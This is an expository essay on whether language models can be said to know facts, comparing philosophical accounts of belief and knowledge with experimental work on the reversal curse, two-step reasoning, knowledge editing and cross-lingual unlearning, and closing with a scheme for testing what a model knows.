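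It isn't obvious what would justify a language model's belief. We could ask the model for its reasons, but Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, warns that the reasoning a model writes out often misrepresents how it reached its answer. We could also count a belief as justified if the model reached it in a way that usually leads to the truth. The guess about Marais might then be justified, because most people with French names probably speak French. But we wouldn't normally say that someone who had never heard of Marais knew his native language.

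Robert Nozick proposed a condition that rules this out. He held that a person who knows something would not believe it if it were false. If Marais had spoken Italian and kept his name, a model relying on "Jean" would still have answered "French". Researchers could test for this by training a model on text about invented people with French names, half of whom grew up speaking Italian. A model that answers "French" for all of them is relying on their names instead of the languages given in the text.

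In the Guetta case, it is hard to decide how many beliefs the model has. A follower of Frege would say that it knows that David Guetta is a DJ but not that Jack Back is. Salmon, who holds that believing something under one guise is enough to believe it, could say that the model believes both, even though it answers "actor".

The Japan case raises a different problem, because a pair of names is neither true nor false until we add a relation. If X means "capital" to the model, then the model may believe that Tokyo is Japan's capital and lack only the English word, like a French speaker who can't follow a question in English. If X means only "these two names go together", the model has no belief about capitals. Wu, Das and colleagues found that one example in words could link many memorised pairs to a familiar relation. But the model may have made that link only when it saw the example, so the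 result doesn't show what X meant to it before.

### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

All these definitions take belief for granted. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, argues that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as a believer would. If you believe that plaid dungarees are hideous, you will tend to say so when asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. On this view, the belief is nothing more than this pattern. Schwitzgebel compares it to a personality trait such as extraversion, which consists of being outgoing in the right ways, even though extraverts' brains are what cause them to be outgoing.

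He defends the view partly on practical grounds. Suppose two friends act, feel and reason the same way about dungarees but have very different brains. If we said that only one of them had a "belief", we would soon need another word for what they share, and that word would be more useful in everyday life.

Schwitzgebel includes conscious experience in the pattern, so whether a model has beliefs in this full sense depends on whether it is conscious. He expects experts to disagree about that for a long time, and therefore defines a substitute, belief*, that leaves experience out. A model with the belief* that Paris is the capital of France would, among other things, consistently say so when asked and often mention it when it was relevant to another question.

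Schwitzgebel calls a case in-between when only part of the pattern is present. Chalmers suggests treating models similarly when their answer to a question depends on how someone asks it. The Guetta case fits this description if we ask what the model believes about the man. In the Japan case, most of the pattern is missing. The model can't name the capital when asked, and presumably can't use the pair to work out where an ambassador to Japan would live.

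The model may show the whole pattern in the Marais case, since it answers "French" every time and might also suggest looking for interviews with Marais in French newspapers. On Schwitzgebel's account the cause of the pattern doesn't matter, so a stable guess from a name is as much a belief* as a memory is. People believe many things on poor grounds, so this is no objection to an account of belief. But anyone who uses belief* to define knowledge must add a condition about where the belief came from.

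Other philosophers reject the account itself. In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) argue that older accounts based on outward behaviour still fail when experience and reasoning are added to them. The main alternative is representationalism, the view that a person believes something when a representation with the right content plays the right causal role in their thinking. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel objects that this view assumes too much about how minds work inside. His objection is weaker for language models, because researchers can inspect and change their internal states.

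### Knowing how

Schwitzgebel took the idea of belief as a set of dispositions from Gilbert Ryle, as he acknowledges in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000). Ryle also distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is so. For example, people speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar. Ryle argued that doing something well can't always depend on consulting a rule first, because people can also consult a rule well or badly. They would then need another rule for consulting the first, and so on without end.

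This standard is the most lenient towards the model in the Japan case. The model can match countries with their capitals without the word "capital", but it may only be reciting a list. To find out, we could leave out Peru, whose capital the model has learned from ordinary text, and then prompt the model with "Peru X". If it answers "Lima", it can apply the relation to new cases.

In the Guetta case, the model's ability is limited to one name. In the Marais case, the model has a fairly useful ability to guess languages from names, but this has little to do with Marais. So if we judge a model by its abilities, we still have to say which ability an answer came from.

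The philosopher L. A. Paul and the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim distinguish two kinds of knowledge in order to assess language models. They grant that models have instrumental knowledge, which means successfully predicting text in some domain. They then consider whether a model could use it to build worldly knowledge, the ordinary kind that people have of the world. In all three cases, the model meets the instrumental standard on the prompts it can handle, however it arrives at its answers.

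Critics object that a language model is like a map or an abacus. A map has no destination of its own, and the knowledge belongs to the people who make and read it. The comparison is fair as far as goals are concerned, but a map doesn't apply a relation to a new case. Agarwal's models did this when a copied hidden state made them give France's language instead of its capital.

### Representations of truth

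A model gives few of the behavioural signs that philosophers use to work out what a person believes. To find out whether someone thinks rain is more likely than snow, we can offer them a dollar if it rains or a dollar if it snows and see which they choose. A language model can't collect the dollar and may not care about it. But researchers can see all its internal states. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, some way that a model marks sentences as true or false and uses the mark to decide what to write.

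They set out four criteria, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What researchers read from the representation is mostly right, on facts they expect the model to know | Other properties, such as "true and easy to check online", give the same results on the same sentences |
| Coherence | Sentences with the same meaning get the same value, and sentences built with "not" or "and" get values that fit their parts | "Most Westerners believe this" can be coherent too |
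| Uniformity | One way of reading the representation works across subjects | The internal direction for truth seems to differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities |
| Use | The model relies on the representation when it produces text | Nobody understands models well enough to say everything a belief should do in them |

A probe's accuracy can mislead if its judgments are not coherent. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann re-examined a probe that had identified true sentences with more than 80% accuracy on a test set without negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell to between 40% and 60%, even after they had trained the probe on other negated sentences. This showed that the probe had not been detecting truth.

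Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the standard of use with a person who is about to go out in the rain and asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. A researcher then changes the model's hidden state so that it represents "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation to give its advice.

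Herrmann and Levinstein chose accuracy over reasonableness because it is much easier to test and does more to explain why a model succeeds. A model trained on misleading text might draw reasonable conclusions that are false. Researchers who want to understand its behaviour could still call these conclusions beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein hope to extend their method to false beliefs once it works for true ones. For now, the method depends on questions with settled answers, which excludes much of what people want to ask a model.

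The coherence criterion seems to count against the model in the Guetta case, because "David Guetta is a DJ" and "Jack Back is a DJ" describe the same state of affairs. In Herrmann and Levinstein's own example, anyone who understands the words can see that "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" match. Matching the two sentences about Guetta also requires knowing that Jack Back is Guetta. Kripke's Pierre doesn't know that "Londres" and "London" name the same city, and he isn't irrational. It would be fairer to call the model incoherent only if it accepts that Jack Back is Guetta and still gives the two names different occupations.

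The four criteria apply to sentences, so they can't yet be applied to "Japan X Tokyo". We would first need to know whether the model treats that string as a claim that could be false. In the Marais case, the model might meet all four criteria, because it could mark the sentence about his language as true based on his name and then use that mark. The accuracy test might not reveal this reliance on names unless it included enough people like Daniel Ceccaldi, whose names suggest the wrong language.

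### A log of what a model believes

Chalmers wants to explain models in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or supposing something to be so. This requires finding out more than whether a model marks a sentence as true. Detecting that the concepts of Japan, Tokyo and a capital are active in a model wouldn't show that it believes Tokyo is Japan's capital, because it might be denying this or supposing it for the sake of argument.

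Chalmers's ideal is a thought log, a running list of a system's attitudes and how strong they are. David Lewis suggested a format for such entries in 1974, while considering how to work out the beliefs of a stranger called Karl from complete physical information about him. Each entry would give an attitude, its degree, the time and a sentence in either Karl's language or ours. Chalmers adds that a fuller log would also include the system's reasons for each attitude.

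A log of this kind would describe the three cases better than a verdict of "knows" or "doesn't know":

- For Guetta, it would have one entry for the sentence with each name, and no one would need to decide whether they expressed the same belief.
- For Japan, it might need new notation, since Chalmers allows for propositions that can't be put into our words or the system's.
- For Marais, it would record a true belief and give his name as the reason.

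Nobody can produce such a log yet, and current methods give only parts of it. In one experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it did not answer "The Eiffel Tower". Edits also seem to follow words more than concepts, since models handle "Cheese" and "Fromage" quite separately. Chalmers concludes that this method doesn't seem to reveal a robust representation of the fact. The editing itself may partly explain these results, because a model ordinarily learns a fact from many different texts.

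Chalmers also distinguishes a dispositional belief, which a model would hold in its weights, from an active judgment in its hidden states. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when asleep. In the same way, the model in the Guetta case could have a stored belief about Guetta that the name "Jack Back" fails to activate.

Chalmers defines attitudes broadly enough to avoid the dispute over whether only a being with a mind can believe anything. For example, we can explain what a thermostat does by saying that it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70, without deciding whether it has a mind.

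### What we really ask a model

Other philosophers and computer scientists doubt that a language model's answers should count as knowledge at all. Shanahan (2024) argues in *Talking about Large Language Models* that when we prompt a model with "The first person to walk on the Moon was", we are really asking which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of a vast body of human text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question. "Little star" is an equally good answer to "Twinkle, twinkle", although it states no fact about the world. The model is doing the same thing in both cases, even though people see a great difference between them.

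Shanahan then imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob, and later a simple chatbot, which country is south of Rwanda. Both answer "Burundi". Bob understands that Alice is asking a question, and he wants to inform her. If she doubts him, he can look at a map, ask someone else or argue the point. The model inside the chatbot has only learned which words tend to follow which. Shanahan argues that knowing "Burundi" is likely to come next is not the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

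He doesn't mind if Alice casually says that the chatbot "knew" the answer. He also accepts that a model stores or encodes knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. But he objects to taking such language literally, because doing so leads people to expect abilities that the system lacks. Bender and Koller's octopus argument supports a similar conclusion on different grounds. They hold that a system can't learn what words mean from their form alone.

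Herrmann and Levinstein reply that Shanahan confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people track the truth in many areas because it helps. A model trained to predict text might likewise come to represent what is true because that improves its predictions. Chalmers adds that developers usually give models further training that rewards true answers. Shanahan thinks this changes little, since the question then becomes which likely words users and raters would most approve of.

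Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, approach the dispute through philosophical theories of representation. On some of these theories, a state represents what it carries information about or what causes it, and on others, it represents what it shares a structure with. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet key conditions of each theory. If they are right, a model's states can be about the country Burundi and not only about the word "Burundi". Whether the model has beliefs also depends on its dispositions to act, which they treat as a separate question.

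Shanahan anticipates the objection that truth might be useful for prediction. He allows that training may produce surprising mechanisms, but says these can't in themselves be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. This seems too strong, because switching off features that separated true from false statements sometimes flipped a Gemma model's output. But those features could reflect what most texts assert, which is usually true, so the result doesn't clearly refute him.

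Shanahan's argument about checking is stronger. Someone who has learned all their geography from books also depends on text, but they can compare it with the world and change their mind, which a model on its own can't do. He therefore thinks the word "belief" becomes less misleading for a whole system that consults outside sources and corrects itself. An assistant that searches the web comes closer to his standard than the bare models tested in most experiments on factual recall. He would still be cautious about it, because people, unlike the assistant, learn language while living and acting together in a shared world.

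Even if Shanahan is right, his argument doesn't distinguish the Guetta, Japan and Marais cases, because on his view the bare model knows nothing in any of them. Alice would still want to know whether the chatbot could answer her question if she used another name for Rwanda. In Shanahan's terms, we can ask what a model encodes and which prompts bring it out.

### The cases compared

The table applies each standard to the three cases. In the Guetta column, "knows" refers to the fact as stated with the name "David Guetta".

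| Standard | Guetta case | Japan case | Marais case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correctly filled blank | Knows | Doesn't know, if the blank uses the word "capital" | Knows |
| True belief | Knows | Depends on what X means to the model | Knows |
| Justified true belief | Knows, if its source was reliable | Depends on what X means to the model | Knows, if a usually reliable clue is a justification |
| Nozick's condition | Knows, if its answer depends on what it read about Guetta | Depends on what X means to the model | Doesn't know |
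| Schwitzgebel's belief* | In between | Mostly absent | Present, if the answer is stable |
| Knowing how | Can recall the fact from one name | Can match the pairs | Can guess a language from a name |
| Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria | Coherent, unless the model accepts that the names match | Can't be applied yet | May meet all four |
| Chalmers's log | A separate entry for each name | An entry that may need new notation | A true belief based on the name |
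| Shanahan's standard | Encodes the fact but doesn't know it | Encodes the pair but doesn't know the fact | Encodes a link between names and languages |

Some of these disagreements are about words. Chalmers thinks that several notions are close to belief, and that arguing over which of them is really belief is at least partly a verbal dispute. A dispute is probably verbal if both sides predict the same answer from the model to each prompt and the same result from each experiment on its hidden states. Frege's followers and Salmon could agree on everything the model does with "Jack Back" and still disagree about whether it believes that Jack Back is a DJ. Much of the dispute over whether a chatbot "really" knows Burundi's location is also verbal.

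Some disputes that remain after such agreement are about more than words. Two people could expect the same behaviour from a model and still disagree about whether it is conscious. If Schwitzgebel is right that full belief involves experience, whether the model is conscious also bears on whether it believes anything. Shanahan claims that no mechanism inside a bare model can be sensitive to truth. That claim is partly about how models work, so experiments can count for or against it.

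Researchers can also investigate factual questions about the three cases without first agreeing on a definition of knowing. These questions are whether the model stores Guetta's occupation once or separately for each name, how it interprets X, and whether text about Marais himself could have changed its answer.

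## What each kind of knowing supports

Besides answering questions with a fact, people draw conclusions from it, update it when the world changes, and sometimes want a model to forget it. Relational recognition and recall by name each help with some of these tasks, and models have most trouble with tasks that need both.

### Reversed questions

Anyone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Language models often can't do this with a fact that appeared in only one order in their training data, a failure known as the reversal curse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, studied it by fine-tuning GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on facts about invented people. In one group of 30 facts, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In another group,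 the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. The training data also included other facts in both orders, which could have taught the model that such sentences can be reversed.

| Order in training | Right answers, same order | Right answers, reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The figure is 50% partly because descriptions are harder to reproduce exactly than names. After name-first training, a model prompted with the description gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. So a misplaced threshold, like the one Gopal and colleagues found for pairs of names, can't explain the failure. Berglund and colleagues suggest that learning to predict a description from a name changes how the model represents the name, but doesn't link the name to the description.

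"The Reversal Curse" reports a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 correctly named 79% of the parents of 1,000 celebrities, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. For the parents it got right, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows the order in which these facts appeared in GPT-4's training data, and its training may have made it less likely to discuss private individuals. But Llama models without such training also did much better at naming the parent than the child.

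The models can use the relation in both directions, since they reversed the fact without difficulty when Berglund and colleagues put it in the prompt. A fair test also needs a reversal that follows from the original. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" is not always a valid inverse of "A is B". For example, "Tom Cruise is an actor" doesn't imply that an actor is always Tom Cruise.

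The gap is much smaller in recent models. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reasoning before answering narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. The facts came from Wikipedia, and GPT-5 may have seen them in both orders, so the result doesn't show that it can reverse a fact it has seen in only one order.

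Changes to training can also help. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes training models on ordinary text and on the same text with the word order reversed, keeping names intact. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the fine-tuning data of a 1-billion-parameter model raised its success on reversed questions from near zero to 50%.

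Such remedies may add a second fact instead of making the original one reversible. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) hid words in the training sentences, so models sometimes had to predict the name from the description. Accuracy on reversed questions about invented celebrities reached 86% in BERT-large and 45% in Gemma 3 4B. It fell to 0% when the hidden words never included the name.

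The models' hidden states for a fact and its reverse remained far apart. In Gemma, a linear probe couldn't distinguish the step between a fact and its reverse from the step between that fact and an unrelated one. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models had probably stored the two directions separately, although the probe could have missed a non-linear link. If they are right, correcting the fact in one direction may leave the other unchanged.

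### Two-step questions

To answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", a model has to get from Russ to his wife, Hay, and from Hay to her birthplace. If it answers immediately, it never writes the middle entity, "Hay". In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught invented facts of this kind to four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The training included both the single facts and the two-step question for 450 couples, but only the single facts for another 243.

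The models recalled the single facts about the 243 couples almost perfectly. They did well on the two-step questions when they wrote out the steps, but no better than chance when they didn't. This may be because a model runs through its layers in order, so it must find Hay in an earlier layer than the one that supplies her birthplace. Balesni and colleagues trained the facts into suitable layers, but this didn't help.

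The models could combine two facts if both had appeared in the same training document or the same prompt. They could also often combine a new fact with one from their original training, so a model that had learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could identify the creator of Kevin's favourite language. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a failure like the one with the couples. Models that could name X's friend and give that friend's birthday almost never gave the birthday of "X's friend" if X had not appeared in two-step training.

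When a model does combine facts, researchers can sometimes find the middle entity in its hidden states. In a model trained for the purpose, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found strong signs of the middle entity by layer 5, at the word for the relation that leads to it. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) gave Gemma-2-27B pairs such as Lausanne–Bern, which match a city with the capital of its country, without naming the country. The model could infer this two-part relation from the examples, and a small number of attention heads were mostly responsible for finding the country. A model can therefore recognise a relation made of two others, although it still has to recall both facts.

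Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, separated following relations from recalling facts. They asked open models questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" with reasoning switched off, using only facts that each model knew individually. In another version, they stated the facts in the prompt under invented names, among 16 similar chains of facts, so the models had to follow the relations but couldn't recall anything about the entities. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered 100% of the two-step questions correctly from the prompt, but only 37% to 64% from memory. With four steps, none got more than 12% right from memory, while Kimi still got 81% right from the prompt.

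Models can't always use facts given in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues also gave models a random network as a list of links and asked them to name a point exactly two links from the start. The same three models succeeded only 9% to 40% of the time. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters that had only learned to predict text. The prompt gave three people's birth years and said which other people were born in the same years. The best models were right about 50% of the time, compared with a third for guessing.

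Models also do better at other kinds of inference when the facts are in the prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that models drew conclusions such as "All X include Z" much better from statements in the prompt than from those learned by fine-tuning. Wu, Das and colleagues' small model showed the same contrast with invented mothers and children. When a conclusion depends on two facts, it helps to put both in the prompt or let the model write out the middle step.

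### Changing a fact

Facts also go out of date. Researchers can update one by training the model further on the new statement, or by calculating a change to its weights. ROME, a method of the latter kind, treats one matrix in a feed-forward layer as a memory. The matrix $W$ turns a vector $k$ at the end of the subject's name into an output $v=Wk$ that helps to produce the answer. To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, ROME works as follows:

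1. Run the model on texts that mention the Eiffel Tower and average the vectors $k$.
2. Find an output $v^*$ that would make the model answer "Rome".
3. Calculate the missing difference, $r=v^*-Wk$.
4. Add the following change to $W$:

$$\Delta W=\frac{r\,k^\top C^{-1}}{k^\top C^{-1}k}.$$

Here $C$ summarises the vectors that ordinary text produces, and including it limits the damage to other facts. Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $k$ gives exactly $r$, so the Eiffel Tower now leads to the desired output. For any other vector $k'$, such as one from another name for the tower, the change is only

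$$\Delta W\,k'=\alpha r,\qquad \alpha=\frac{k^\top C^{-1}k'}{k^\top C^{-1}k}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.2, the other name gets a fifth of the change, so an edit should reach another name only if the model already represents the two names similarly at that layer. Nishida and colleagues' results with RedirectQA suggest that we can't assume it does.

In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used this formula to study why edits often fail to carry over to other languages. They edited Llama-3.1-8B in English and tested it in five languages. The table shows how often the new answer was more probable than the old one after editing with ROME or AlphaEdit, a later method designed to better protect existing facts.

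| Method | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 51% | 73% | 50% | 47% | 34% |
| AlphaEdit | 97% | 90% | 59% | 54% | 58% |

AlphaEdit's edits carried over well to German but much less well to the other languages. ROME was weak on these facts even in English, so not all its failures can be due to the change of language. The score also counts cases where the model already preferred the new answer before the edit, which may make transfer look better than it was.

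The formula suggests two obstacles. In ROME's English edits, $\alpha$ averaged 0.21 for German and only 0.025 for Hindi, so hardly any of the change reached the Hindi question. The change may also point in the wrong direction. Let $r'$ be the change that an edit made directly in Hindi would require. Verma and colleagues split it into a part along the English change, $\gamma r$, and a part at right angles to it, $r'_\perp$. The remaining error is then

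$$\frac{\|r'-\alpha r\|^2}{\|r\|^2}=(\gamma-\alpha)^2+\frac{\|r'_\perp\|^2}{\|r\|^2}.$$

With the average values for Hindi, this gives roughly $(0.23-0.025)^2+0.90^2\approx 0.04+0.81$. About 95% of the error comes from the part at right angles to the English edit, so making that edit stronger would not remove it. Choosing the best layer separately for each fact reduced this part, but most of it remained.

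Verma and colleagues then trained the model to represent matching facts more similarly across languages. For Hindi, $\alpha$ rose from 0.025 to 0.62, but the part at right angles remained large. ROME's success rate rose from 47% to 59% in Urdu and from 34% to 40% in Chinese, stayed about the same in Hindi, and fell from 73% to 61% in German.

The study's account describes a real obstacle for these editing methods but predicts the results of individual edits poorly. The correlation between the size of the error and the loss from editing in English was only 0.11 to 0.22. In Urdu, the formula gives a larger average error after the extra training, even though more edits succeeded. The study also doesn't rule out knowledge shared across languages, because the layer where a method writes a fact isn't necessarily where the model normally stores it.

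Some of the difficulty arises within a single language, because rewording or reversing a statement already requires a rather different change. For 21 facts, Verma and colleagues measured the length of the part of each change at right angles to the English change, relative to the length of the English change. It was 0.72 for an English paraphrase and 0.83 for the reversed English statement, about the same as for a German translation. It was larger for more distant languages, at 0.94 for Hindi and 1.03 for Chinese.

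*CLM-Bench* (2026) likewise reports that edits in two languages point in almost unrelated directions. An edit made with both languages was nearly the sum of the separate edits, which suggests that including each language in the edit is a practical remedy. However, *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) reports that its method, LangEdit, can carry English edits over to languages not used in the editing. The test is to teach a model in English that Carl Sagan worked at the BBC, then ask it in Spanish where he worked.

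### Implied facts

An edit should also change whatever follows from the new fact. If a woman becomes a citizen of Japan, the head of state of her country changes too. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested such questions in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the models recalled the new facts 97% to 100% of the time but answered only about 30% of the two-step questions that depended on them, compared with 51% to 54% of comparable questions that depended on their original facts. The fine-tuned models often gave the middle entity as the answer, such as "Japan" for the head of state.

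Shi argues that fine-tuning trains the model to output "Japan" without making it represent the woman's country as Japan in the middle layers, where the next step uses it. To test this, Shi replaced the hidden state at the end of a phrase such as "her country of citizenship" with the model's own state for the new country. Accuracy rose from 21–28% to 35–55%, depending on the model and the editing method. Inserting the state for the old country or an unrelated one didn't have this effect, so the model could still take the second step when it had the right middle entity.

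Shi then added a training goal that brings the two states together. If $h$ is the state at the end of the phrase and $e$ is the original model's state for "Japan" in a neutral sentence, the goal is to reduce

$$\frac{\|h-e\|^2}{\|e\|^2}.$$

The models now answered 62% to 71% of the two-step questions, more than with their original facts. This also fits Balesni and colleagues' finding that models can combine a new fact with an old one. But the edits damaged other knowledge. When Shi changed a fact such as one person's citizenship in Qwen2.5-7B, the model kept only 42% of its right answers about the same relation for other subjects after ordinary fine-tuning, and 66% with the new method.

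Recall by name is enough to check that an edit worked in its original wording. Relational recognition helps identify which other facts should change and which should stay the same. To make those other changes, the model has to connect the new fact with the relation, and often with other names for the entity.

### Removing a fact

Unlearning methods are meant to make a model forget a private or dangerous fact without retraining it from scratch. They usually train the model further so that it stops giving the answer. If people can still get the answer by asking in another language, the removal has failed for most purposes.

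*Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found that removal in one language mostly affected that language, with some transfer between similar languages such as English and French. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) measured how much remained available in other languages after a fact became inaccessible in one. For each of the eight starting languages, some facts remained available in languages the removal had not covered. English had the lowest scores for what remained.

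*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) emphasises that forgetting often transfers in part between languages, and takes this as evidence that models store facts in a form shared across languages. That conclusion may go too far, because unlearning might weaken a model's answers in general. The study also found that removing a fact in several languages at once made the model forget more, and more evenly, in the languages left out.

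Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* that unlearning suppressed facts in the models they studied instead of erasing them. They taught models facts in five languages, then made them unlearn the facts in various combinations of those languages. Unlearning transferred most strongly between languages that shared a script and a family. It mainly changed the later layers, where the model turns its internal representation into words. Adding a single direction to the hidden states recovered 50% of the unlearned knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model, across languages.

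A model's failure to answer a question is therefore weak evidence that a fact has been removed, especially since models can have hidden knowledge that they never express. A good test would try other names, reversed questions and multiple choice, and would also try to recover the fact. It should also check whether the model has kept related facts. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) notes that earlier studies did not test whether models kept other facts with the same relation. A model that has forgotten one person's address should still understand what an address is and know the addresses of public buildings.

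### Testing a model

A right answer shows that the model can answer that question. In recent models, it is also fair evidence that the model can answer the question when it is reworded, since Calderon and colleagues found no significant overall effect of wording in 13 models. It is much weaker evidence that the model can answer reversed questions, two-step questions or questions that use other names.

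A wrong answer shows only that the model failed under the conditions tested. Before concluding that it doesn't know the fact, a tester should try a more familiar name, allow reasoning and offer a choice of answers.

If a model can complete an analogy but can't give the answer without the example pair, as in Lee and colleagues' tests, that is evidence that it inferred the relation and recalled the fact. A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

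Combining tests tells us more. Take the fact that the capital of Ivory Coast is Yamoussoukro. It is a useful example because the largest city, Abidjan, is better known, and the country's name gives no clue to the answer. "Côte d'Ivoire" is also a name for the country in both English and German, so a tester can change the language and keep the name. The tests are:

- Two names: "Côte d'Ivoire", and "Ivory Coast" or its German equivalent, "Elfenbeinküste".
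- Two languages: English and German.
- Two question forms: "What is the capital of Ivory Coast?" and "With which letter does the name of Ivory Coast's capital begin?" For the letter question, the model has to find the city without writing it.
- One recognition test: choose the pair that matches Australia–Canberra from Ivory Coast–Yamoussoukro, Ivory Coast–Abidjan and Ivory Coast–Bouaké. Canberra is not Australia's largest city, and Bouaké prevents the model from succeeding just by avoiding the largest one.

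The table shows three invented patterns of results.

| Test | Can't build on the fact | Misses one name | Recognises only |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, "Ivory Coast", capital | Right | Right | Wrong |
| English, "Ivory Coast", letter | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| English, "Côte d'Ivoire", capital | Right | Right | Wrong |
| English, "Côte d'Ivoire", letter | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| German, "Elfenbeinküste", capital | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
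| German, "Elfenbeinküste", letter | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| German, "Côte d'Ivoire", capital | Right | Right | Wrong |
| German, "Côte d'Ivoire", letter | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Matching pair | Right | Right | Right |

The model that can't build on the fact recalls it under both names and in both languages. If it can give the first letter of "Yamoussoukro" when given the word, it has trouble combining the steps. Letting it write the city's name first should help. We can rely on this model for the capital, but not for conclusions it has to draw without writing.

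The model that misses one name answers German questions about "Côte d'Ivoire", so it understands the question and can use the fact in German. It fails when the question says "Elfenbeinküste", and adding "Côte d'Ivoire" in brackets may be enough to fix that. A test of whether a fact has been removed also needs several names, because someone who asked only about "Elfenbeinküste" would think the fact was gone before anyone had tried to remove it.

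The model that only recognises the fact is harder to interpret. It may have stored the fact but be unable to recall it, especially if it keeps answering "Abidjan". Or it may have guessed, since it had a one in three chance of choosing the right pair. The tester could change the order of the options, use other example pairs such as Brazil–Brasília, and see whether reasoning helps. If the model keeps choosing correctly but never produces the answer, we can say that it recognises this capital but not that it can recall it.

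Guessing and chance variation can produce any of these patterns for a single fact, so a real test would repeat the grid for many facts. Calderon and colleagues used ten questions per fact.

| Use | What relational recognition gives | What recall by name gives | What needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Applying relations to facts in the prompt | Answers to single questions in a familiar form | Reversed and two-step questions answered from memory |
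| Changing a fact | A guide to which related facts should change or stay | A check that the new answer appears in the words of the edit | Carrying the change to implied facts under other names and in other languages |
| Removing a fact | A check that the relation still works for other entities | A check that the answer no longer appears under the names and languages tried | Removing one fact everywhere while keeping others with the same relation |
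| Testing a model | Evidence that it can use the relation without its name | Evidence that it can produce the fact under that name | Telling a missing relation from a missing fact |
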